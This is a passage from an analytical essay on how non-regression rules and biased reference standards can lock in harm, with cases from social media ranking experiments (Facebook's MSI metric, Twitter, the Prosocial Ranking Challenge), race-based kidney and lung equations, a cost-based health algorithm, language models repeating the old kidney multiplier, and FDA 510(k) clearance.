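δ ≤ −m

and has to produce enough evidence to conclude that

δ > −m

In practice, the team calculates a range of plausible effects, and the change passes if the bottom of that range is above −m.

Suppose a video platform tests a ranker that cuts exposure to harmful videos by 10%. Time spent falls by 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and the largest drop the platform accepts is 0.3%. The lower bound at 95% confidence is −0.5 − 1.64 × 0.1, or about −0.66%, so the change fails. It would also fail if it cut harmful exposure by 50% for the same loss of time, because the rule doesn't weigh reduced harm against lost time.

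Even a change that does not reduce time spent can fail the test. To pass, its measured effect has to be above about −0.14%, which happens 91% of the time when the true effect is zero. With a quarter as many users, the standard error doubles, so the measured effect has to be slightly positive, and a change with no true effect passes only 44% of the time.

Extra guardrails make a harmless change less likely to pass. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Schultzberg and colleagues solve this by planning the test around the whole decision. Raising the chance of passing each guardrail to 96% guarantees at least an 80% chance of passing all five, but it takes more users. A team that skips this planning will keep the current ranker far more often than it intends to.

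The rule also makes some harmful changes easier to introduce than to undo. Suppose that a year earlier the platform had adopted a change that raised time spent by 0.5% and exposure to harmful videos by 11%. The change passed because time spent was the success metric and nobody had made harmful exposure a guardrail. The new ranker, which cuts exposure by 10% and time spent by 0.5%, would almost exactly reverse that change, but it fails because it reduces time spent. Adding a guardrail on harmful exposure now would prevent further increases but leave the current level in place.

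A company could instead combine its metrics into one score, called an overall evaluation criterion. If the platform valued a 10% cut in harmful exposure as highly as 1% of time spent, the new ranker would pass. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that such a score requires long research and broad agreement within a company, and that one score may not suit a large and varied business. They are probably right about the difficulty, but a guardrail also weighs time spent against harm, because it rejects any change that reduces time spent by more than 0.3%, however much the change reduces harm.

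### Logs from the current ranker

Live tests require time and users, so engineers often screen proposed changes first on logs, the records of what people saw and how they responded. These logs have the same selective labels problem as a lender's files, because the current ranker chose what people saw and the logs don't show how they would have responded to other items.

Suppose the platform's logs contain 200,000 views of celebrity gossip videos and 200 views of local history videos. Viewers finished the video in 6% of the gossip views and 5% of the history views. The gossip figure is accurate to about 0.1 percentage points, but the true rate for local history could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. A cautious algorithm such as SPIBB would keep showing local history as rarely as before.

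The 200 views may also be unrepresentative. The ranker may have shown local history only to enthusiasts, or only at the bottom of the feed, where few people look. A candidate ranker also gets no credit in the logs for recommending a good video that the current ranker never showed, just as a hiring model gets none for choosing a good applicant whom the recruiters never interviewed.

Filling this gap does much less harm than in lending, because a dull video wastes only a few seconds of the viewer's time. With 20,000 randomly assigned views of local history videos, the platform could estimate their finishing rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. But if the platform fills 1% of its slots with random videos, and these hold people's attention half as long as the usual ones, total viewing time falls by 0.5%. With a guardrail margin of 0.3%, the platform would have to reject the experiment,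 even though it could show whether the ranker underrates some videos.

### Meaningful social interactions at Facebook

Internal documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show how a company applied this kind of rule. In January 2018, Facebook reorganised its News Feed around a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that a like on a post earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points with multipliers for how closely the poster and the person responding were connected.

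Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Another reason, according to internal memos, was that people were commenting and posting less. Time spent did fall, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. So Facebook was willing to accept a drop in time spent when it cared more about another metric.

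The point values were partly guesswork. According to an internal note cited in a CNN report carried by KEYT, a team had little more than a month to decide how much a like or a comment should count. The team surveyed tens of thousands of users and analysed the company's data. A Facebook spokeswoman said MSI came out of a significant amount of research and that the company tested various versions before launch. Later proposals to reduce harm still had to be measured against this score, which was only a few years old.

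The new ranking formula changed what people posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the formula had shifted the party's posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. An A/B test can easily miss this effect, because a party has little reason to change its posts for the few users in a test and adapts once the new formula reaches everyone.

Facebook's data scientists focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that promoted posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed from person to person. Early tests showed that reducing its role for political and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other content. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but that "we wouldn't launch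 if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That is a non-regression rule that allows any loss short of "material". Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* proposes a similar comparison. It describes a plan to test three ways of slowing inflammatory content in countries at risk of violence, and to judge each by its effect on inflammatory content, misinformation and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". One of the three removed downstream MSI from the ranking of all posts, so the MSI metric partly measured the kind of activity that this change was meant to stop promoting.

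Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that in 2017 Facebook began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the value of the angry reaction that year, but Facebook dropped a worldwide change at the last minute. It cut the value to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their level of activity did not change.

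So Facebook kept a harmful setting for at least a year when it could have removed it without measurably reducing activity. The guardrail doesn't seem to explain this delay, since a staff member wrote that "the voice of caution won out", meaning caution about treating one emotion differently from another. People can defend an existing setting even when no formal rule requires it.

Facebook replied in a 2021 staff memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that research on well-being had heavily driven the MSI change, that US polarization began decades before social media, and that polarization had fallen in several countries where many people use social media. According to The Daily Beast's *These Are the Most Damning Bits From ‘The Facebook Papers’*, company spokesman Andy Stone said it was false that Facebook made profits at the expense of people's safety.

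These are fair points about the causes of polarization, which cannot be resolved from the leaked documents. But they don't address the narrower complaint that a change known to reduce false content was acceptable only if it left MSI more or less intact. The company's best evidence against that complaint is the changes it did accept, including the limits on downstream MSI for political and health posts. In August 2021 it also said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that the downsides of engagement metrics for such topics outweighed the benefits.

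### What Twitter users said they wanted

An engagement guardrail makes more sense if engagement reflects what people value. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets picked by Twitter's engagement ranker and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order.

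| Measure | Engagement ranker compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | 0.47 higher |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | 0.24 higher |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | 0.17 worse |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | 0.06 higher |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | 0.18 lower |

Overall, readers slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranker to a plain list of recent tweets, but they liked its political choices less than the political tweets in that list. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranker made people spend more time on the site. If its political choices contribute to that extra time, a rule against reducing time spent protects tweets that readers say they would rather not see.

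Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person said they wanted. This timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly changed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. A platform could do better still, because it can choose from far more than these 20 or so tweets, half of which the engagement ranker had picked.

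The ranker also influences the newest-first timeline used as the baseline, because people follow accounts the ranker has shown them and authors learn to write what it promotes. The study may therefore understate the ranker's long-run effect. It also covered only two weeks, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

### Changing the feed from outside

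CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains that experiments on a platform usually need the company's cooperation, which companies rarely give. Researchers have got around this with browser extensions that rearrange a feed on the user's computer. In a 2025 experiment published in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues used one to move posts expressing partisan animosity further down people's feeds on X. After ten days, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party had narrowed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

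*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five new rankers for up to six months. Two of the rankers promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of those also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or appealed to both parties. The fifth added news from 95 sources.

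On average, the new rankers narrowed the gap in feelings about the parties by 1.5 points, about as much as the gap has widened every two and a half years over the long run. Adding news and demoting outrage had the clearest effects. The researchers found no significant change in empathy for the other side or in support for political violence.

This is modest evidence. Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes, and the combined polarization result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, so it could be chance. All five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, though all were compared with the same control group. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that also changed its phone app might see a larger effect.

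Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The Facebook loss, about 22 seconds, would fit within a 0.3% margin only if people averaged more than two hours a day on desktop Facebook, so the combined change would almost certainly fail there. On X, four of the five rankers appeared to increase active time, so a company following the same rule could have released them. At least for desktop time, X's own ranker was not the best available, and a harm-reducing change did not have to reduce engagement.

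### Which feed was the baseline in 2020?

Meta worked with outside academics on a set of experiments during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that moved consenting users from Facebook's normal ranker to a newest-first feed between September 24 and December 23. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their polarization did not measurably change. The result suggested that Facebook's algorithm was reducing misinformation.

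But Facebook was not running its ranker as normal. Around the election, the company introduced 63 emergency "break glass" measures, some meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period.

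A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with Facebook's ranker than with the newest-first feed. With the newest-first share set to 100, the ranker's share is about 59. If the emergency measures lowered the ranker's share by 24% throughout the experiment and had no effect on the newest-first feed, the ranker's share would have been about 78 without them, and its advantage would have been 22% instead of 41%.

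The size of the correction is uncertain because the measures covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate. Their criticism casts doubt on the size of the normal ranker's advantage, but it doesn't show that the ranker had no advantage.

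Guess and colleagues replied that their results applied to the ranker Facebook used at the time, that their original paper had warned that a different ranker might give different results, and that their overall conclusions still stood. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had publicly announced the measures but the research team had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

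The finding about attitudes has held up better. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) report another experiment from the same election. Cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. A platform shouldn't assume that removing misinformation will reduce polarization within a few months.

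Facebook also had to choose a baseline when it decided whether to keep the emergency measures. Removing them looked like a regression from the feed of December 2020, but like a return to normal service compared with the feed of the previous summer. If the untrustworthy share went back to its earlier level, it rose by about 32%. Facebook described the measures as blunt tools that had also suppressed plenty of ordinary content, and said it lifted them when conditions improved, although it kept some permanently. The suppression of ordinary content is a reason to lift the cruder measures, but not to treat the old level of misinformation as acceptable.

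### The case for an engagement floor

Supporters of engagement metrics argue that people show what they want by what they use. Munger, a political scientist, sees the drop in time people spend on newest-first feeds as a sign that those feeds are worse. Survey answers can also mislead. According to The Verge, the head of Facebook, Tom Alison, testified in an antitrust trial that users who got more posts from friends visited less, even though surveys suggested they wanted such posts.

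A feed also has to keep its users to do them any good. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote an employee who wrote that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off. Meta warns in its financial filings that lower engagement could seriously harm its revenue. A change that drives users to a rival with a worse ranker may not reduce harm.

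These are good arguments for having some floor, but weaker ones for setting it 0.3% below today's level. A platform can survive a 0.5% drop, and people also spend time on things they regret. Time spent is also an imperfect guide to revenue. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) recounts that Facebook made more money when it nearly turned off ranking for 0.05% of users, although their experience got worse.

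Small losses in engagement add up, which is the best reason for a tight margin, but a company could instead limit the total loss. For example, it could let all safety changes together reduce time spent by up to 2% each year. The team with the 10% cut in harmful exposure could then use 0.5% of time spent from that 2%, if it showed that no better use was available. Competition is less of an obstacle where every large platform faces similar obligations, such as the risk-mitigation duties in the EU's Digital Services Act.

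### Longer tests and user surveys

A long-run holdout is a group of users who stay on an older ranker for months or years while everyone else gets the updates. It lets a company measure the combined effect of many changes, including small losses from changes that each passed on their own. It also gives users' habits time to adjust. Stray and colleagues note that industry experience suggests this takes about three months.

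Suppose the harm-reducing ranker reduces time spent by 0.5% in its first two weeks but by only 0.1% after six months, because some people who were getting tired of the feed start coming back. With a precise enough test, it would now pass. The loss could also grow to 1%, which would give the company better evidence for rejecting the ranker. A holdout still can't measure how posters would respond to a different ranker, because both groups see posts written for the ranker that most people use. To measure that response, a platform would have to change the feed for a whole country or some other fairly separate community.

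User surveys would catch some problems that engagement metrics miss. Facebook's repeated surveys in summer 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse after the MSI change. If those answers had counted as a guardrail metric, the company would have had to reconsider a change that was doing well on comments and daily users. Meta already asks people whether posts were "worth your time" and uses the answers to help rank other posts, so it has a way to collect this feedback.

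Survey results depend partly on what the questions ask. Tech Policy Press describes an internal Facebook study in which large ranking changes had no measurable effect on answers to broad questions about well-being. The researchers suggested asking about specific experiences, such as whether a person had recently seen a certain kind of content. If a company blocks a change only when a survey detects harm, it will let almost any change through when the answers barely respond to the feed. A company that requires proof that satisfaction has not fallen will block almost every change if the answers are noisy.

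A survey guardrail can also keep the current ranker in place by blocking a useful change. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the ranker that added news reduced polarization but lowered an index of users' experiences by 0.068 standard deviations. The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarization by nearly as much, without a significant fall in that index. A strict survey guardrail would probably have blocked the first ranker. It might have allowed the second on X, but on Facebook that ranker would still have had to meet the limit on lost time.

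## Clinical decision support: when the accepted measurement is itself biased

Hospitals often have no direct way to tell which of two diagnoses was right. They rely on a reference standard, such as a radiologist's reading, a laboratory formula or the diagnosis in a patient's file, which developers treat as correct when they train or test a tool. Developers of clinical decision support, software that gives doctors a risk score or a recommendation, usually have to show that it agrees with the standard. If the standard is wrong in a consistent way, a tool that avoids the error will score worse than one that repeats it.

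Suppose a disease affects 100 of a hospital's 500 White patients and 100 of its 500 Black patients. The accepted test detects 90 of the White cases and 70 of the Black cases, and never gives a false alarm. The hospital uses the test's results to score two new tools. The first tool copies the test exactly, so it gets a perfect score and misses 40 sick people. The second finds all 200 cases, but the hospital records the 40 that the test missed as false alarms.

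A check for racial bias would also count against the better tool. Among patients the accepted test classified as healthy, the tool flags 30 of 430 Black patients (7%) and 10 of 410 White patients (2.4%). Its apparent false alarm rate is almost three times as high for Black patients because the accepted test misses more of them. If the developer lowered the rate for Black patients to match the rate for White patients, the tool would miss about 20 sick Black patients. Wachter and colleagues' warning about bias-preserving metrics applies here, since comparing error rates is reliable only if the labels that define an error are accurate.

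### The race multiplier in the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. According to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*, earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR. The 2009 version of the standard equation, CKD-EPI, therefore multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159.

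In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls below 20. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation estimated a GFR of 18.0 if he was not Black and 20.9 if he was, so only the non-Black man qualified on the same blood test result. If the unadjusted estimate was falling by 3 points a year, the equation's race multiplier made a Black man qualify about 11 months later.

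Anyone who tested software against these estimates built the multiplier into the test. An alert that identified the Black patient as ready for the waiting list would have counted as a false alarm.

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race. It recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation, published in 2021:

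GFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Scr is the creatinine level, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The result for the 50-year-old man is 19.1, whatever his race. A Black man with this blood test now qualifies, and a man of another race still qualifies. The second man's estimate is about a point higher than under the old equation, so he would have reached the threshold slightly later.

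McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, describes hospitals' adoption of the 2021 equation as uneven. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still calling for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in medication decisions.

### Giving back waiting time

Starting in mid-2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for US transplants, required race-free estimates for new registrations. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out, this did not help Black patients who were already on the list. They kept the later start dates that the old equation had given them, which left them lower in the queue.

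The network's board approved a correction that December. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* explains that the policy, in effect from January 5, 2023, backdates the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old equation had disadvantaged. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*. The total was 51,061 years, a mean of about 2.4 per person, so some people gained far more than the median.

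These figures come from a study of 181,314 transplant candidates by Khazanchi and colleagues, published in March 2026. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The study compared rates before and after the change, so other changes around the same time could have contributed. But HCPLive (2026) reports that transplants from living donors, which don't depend on a place in the queue, did not change significantly. This makes the waiting-time policy a more likely cause.

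If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates, who made up 31% of the total, would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for everyone else. The study found no significant loss for other candidates, though a loss that small would be easy to miss. Any such loss would have removed an advantage they held only because of the equation.

The correction also missed many people. In its first year, 32% of Black candidates' listings were corrected, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 received extra waiting time, but 104 lacked the laboratory records to prove when they would have qualified. Another 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died. People who saw a kidney specialist late are probably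 the least likely to have old test results, so a correction that relies on those results can leave out the patients the health system served worst.

### What counts as normal for a lung

Kidney researchers can check an estimate against a directly measured GFR, but with lung function the difficulty is deciding what a healthy result would be. In spirometry, a patient blows hard into a machine that records how much air comes out, including the volume in the first second (FEV1). Doctors compare the result with the volume expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height.

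In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published equations that set different expected lung volumes for different racial groups. Healthy Black volunteers had blown out less air on average, so the equations treated a lower volume as normal for Black patients. But if pollution, dangerous jobs or poverty had caused part of the gap, the equations treated the resulting lung damage as normal too.

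The initiative's 2022 equation, GLI-Global, uses the same expected values for every racial group, based on an average that weights each group equally. The American Thoracic Society recommended the switch in April 2023. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, dispute the idea that the new equation makes no assumption about the causes of the gap. Using survey data on 9,878 American adults, they calculated that it moves the expected FEV1 for Black patients 62% of the way towards the old expectation for White patients. This is equivalent to assuming that harmful exposures cause 62% of the gap and that the rest is natural. The old equations implicitly set that share at zero, and the true share is unknown.

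Suppose the old equations expected 4.0 litres from a White patient and 3.4 from a Black patient of the same age, sex and height. Moving 62% of the way up from 3.4 gives a new expectation of 3.77 for both. If doctors treat anything below 80% of the expected volume as abnormal, the results change as follows:

| Measured volume | Black patient, old | White patient, old | Either patient, new |
|---|---|---|---|
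| 2.9 litres | 85% | 73% | 77% |
| 3.1 litres | 91% | 78% | 82% |

The Black patient with 2.9 litres goes from normal to abnormal, while the White patient with 3.1 litres goes from abnormal to normal. Real data show the same pattern. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the switch raised the number of Black people classified as having a restrictive impairment, meaning abnormally small lung volumes, by nearly 40%.

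An abnormal lung test result can lead to earlier treatment, a higher disability payment or more priority for a lung transplant, but it can also rule someone out of firefighting or lung cancer surgery. Adjusting results for race hid disease in the clinic, but it also protected people looking for work. Adibi and Sadatsafavi recount that in 1978 the US workplace safety regulator required the adjustment in its cotton dust standard to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants over their lung tests.

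One way to choose between the equations is to compare how well they predict patient outcomes. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports growing evidence that GLI-Global predicts breathlessness, walking distance and death at least as well as the race-specific equations do. This evidence is a good argument for using GLI-Global in clinics, but it matters less to a fire service, which needs to know whether an applicant can do the job and could test that directly.

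### Spending as a measure of need

The kidney and lung equations used race openly, but an algorithm can have a similar effect without using race at all. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed this in a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The developers wanted to find people with complex health needs but trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year.

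The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm forecast spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Closing that gap would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

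Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

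A hospital that required any replacement to capture costs as well as the first model would reject the third, which captures 27% less. But the first model captures 29% less illness than the third, so it would fail if the hospital compared them on illness instead. A careful comparison can therefore still give the wrong answer if the hospital never asks whether it wants to predict spending.

Cost was an understandable choice because the programme aimed partly to save money, insurers already held the data, and the industry used cost to judge this kind of software. Diagnosed chronic conditions are an imperfect measure too, because people with poor access to care may go undiagnosed. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure, which showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

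Doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients, so they could have corrected some of the bias, but they corrected little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, they were planning to include such improvements in a future version.

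### Knee pain and radiologists' grades

Expert opinion can also be a biased standard. When radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on X-rays as equally severe in Black and White patients, the Black patients report more pain. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the pain worse. Another is that the grading scale misses some of the damage.

Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation in 2021 by training a model on patients' own reports of pain instead of radiologists' grades. As *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes, they used X-rays from a long-running study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained the model on 2,877 people to predict a pain score for each knee, then tested it on another 1,295.

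They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity explained. Radiologists' grades explained 9% of the gap and the model's scores explained 43%. So the X-rays seem to contain signs of painful damage that the usual grades leave out. A hospital that tested the model by its agreement with radiologists would have counted its use of those signs as mistakes.

A model could also predict more pain for Black patients by identifying their race from a knee X-ray, without finding any damage. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that some AI models can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, even though doctors can see nothing in the image that reveals it. A hospital can check for this by testing whether the score also predicts differences in pain among Black patients. It would also need to know whether treatment helps the patients whom the model rates as severe, because surgery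 may not relieve pain even when the model predicts it more accurately.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out the study by Pierson and colleagues because they built their model to remedy a disparity, while most work in the field looks for bias in existing models.

### Retired formulas in language models

After medical societies withdraw an equation, the papers and textbooks that present it remain available, and developers train language models on large amounts of such text. *Same child, different risk* cites earlier work in which four major commercial models repeated debunked claims about race and medicine.

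Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how strongly the old kidney equation persisted in three LLMs. They made up 20,000 patients with different ages, sexes, races and creatinine levels, and asked each model to estimate every patient's GFR. They then fitted the CKD-EPI formula to the answers to find the multiplier each model in effect applied to Black patients.

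| | Multiplier for Black patients | An estimate of 18 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so these figures don't describe what a hospital would use today. A hospital also has no reason to ask a chatbot for a GFR when its laboratory already calculates one. The greater risk is that a model applies the old assumption when it summarises a case or suggests a referral, where nobody would see a number to check. Gemini's result shows that a language model can avoid this problem.

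A hospital that tested the models against its own older records could easily pick the wrong one. If the records date from 2018, when the 2009 equation was in use, GPT-4's multiplier would fit them almost perfectly, while Gemini's estimates would be about 13% below the recorded values for every Black patient. Other things being equal, Gemini would look less accurate for Black patients because it had dropped the multiplier.

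Old formulas also survive because nobody is clearly responsible for removing them. The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF) points out that clinicians, software vendors, specialist societies and insurers each control part of the process, which makes it hard for them to coordinate. It also warns that AI tools could spread the existing biases further.

### Does removing race make a tool less accurate?

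The kidney equation is an example of an accepted measurement that can be biased. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests, reports that the 2021 equation tends to slightly underestimate GFR for Black people and slightly overestimate it for others, and that the 2009 equation is more accurate for people who are not Black. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two studies that reached different conclusions. Inker and colleagues found that an equation without race put patients in the correct stage of kidney disease about as often as before, with a modest bias. Hsu and colleagues found that leaving race out produced larger bias and poorer accuracy.

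These studies compared the equations with measured GFR, so the loss of accuracy is real. In the hospital example, by contrast, the better tool's apparent false alarms were only disagreements with a flawed test. A strict non-regression rule on accuracy, with a separate minimum for each group and no margin, would probably have blocked the 2021 equation.

The task force did not use such a rule. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists accuracy against measured GFR as one of six considerations, alongside factors such as the consequences for patients and how easily laboratories could make the change. That seems right, because the harm from an error depends on its direction and on the decision that follows. An estimate that is slightly too low puts a patient on the transplant list early, but it could also lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose of a drug that the kidneys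 clear.

For other tools, keeping race may be the better choice. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that two medical societies refused to remove it from their calculators for the risks of chest surgery and of fractures caused by osteoporosis, because they judged that the loss of accuracy would disproportionately affect underserved groups. This is a serious reason to keep a variable if the societies measured accuracy against what happened to patients, but a much weaker one if they measured it against earlier doctors' decisions.

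Better information can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that rises as the kidneys fail, and race made no difference to the accuracy of the equations based on it. Both Inker's and Hsu's teams recommended it as a promising way to estimate GFR without a race adjustment. Testing for it more widely would help patients more than further argument over how to adjust creatinine.

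Changing a standard also disrupts comparisons over time. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people and most dialysis patients, rates dialysis centres on how many of their patients die, adjusted for the kind of patients they treat. It is now losing the race and ethnicity data it used in the adjustment. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026), thousands of centres could appear to get better or worse with no change in their care. A hospital that adopts a new equation can limit this confusion by reporting results under both the old and new equations for a year or two.

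### When experts are the only check

Many scans and clinical notes have no direct measurement or clear later outcome to check a tool against. Experts are right most of the time, so a tool that often disagrees with them is usually bad, and a hospital that ignored their judgement would adopt many dangerous tools. Developers also have commercial reasons to match the experts, particularly if they seek clearance by showing that a device is equivalent to one already on the market.

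But a hospital can learn more by breaking the disagreements down by patient group than by computing a single score. Suppose a tool differs from the radiologists on 100 of 1,000 scans, 30 of them from Black patients, and a further check shows that the tool was right about 15 of those 30 scans and only 5 of the other 70. The radiologists were right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, which supports keeping them as the standard. But they were right in only 15 of the 30 disagreements about Black patients, no better than the tool, so the hospital has good reason to suspect that the standard is failing that group.

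The further check has to be independent of the original error. A second panel of radiologists using the same grading scale would probably miss the same knee damage as the first. Patients' reports, laboratory tests and later hospital visits are more useful, though each has its own gaps. Doctors tend to order follow-up tests for the patients they are worried about, which brings back the selective labels problem. To learn about the rest, the hospital would have to follow up a random sample of the patients whom both the tool and the radiologists classified as healthy.

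This takes time and money that a small clinic may not have. Large hospitals and manufacturers have less of an excuse. The chronic conditions and test results that exposed the bias in the spending algorithm came from the hospital's existing records, and the manufacturer confirmed the problem using data it already had.

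## Rules that forbid getting worse

Safety rules for railways, driverless cars and large AI models often require a new system to be at least as safe as an existing one. The US has a similar non-regression rule for most kinds of medical AI, which a manufacturer can put on the market by showing that its product is equivalent to one already on sale. The EU's AI Act protects the status quo in another way, by exempting many systems that are in use before its main requirements take effect.

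### How 510(k) clearance works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only a subset of health care AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). For those devices, the usual route to market is 510(k) clearance, which takes its name from a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It works as follows:

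1. The manufacturer chooses a predicate, a device that is already legally on the market.
2. The FDA checks that the two devices have the same intended use.
3. The FDA compares their technology. A difference is acceptable unless it raises different questions about safety and effectiveness.
4. Where the technology differs, the manufacturer provides data to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

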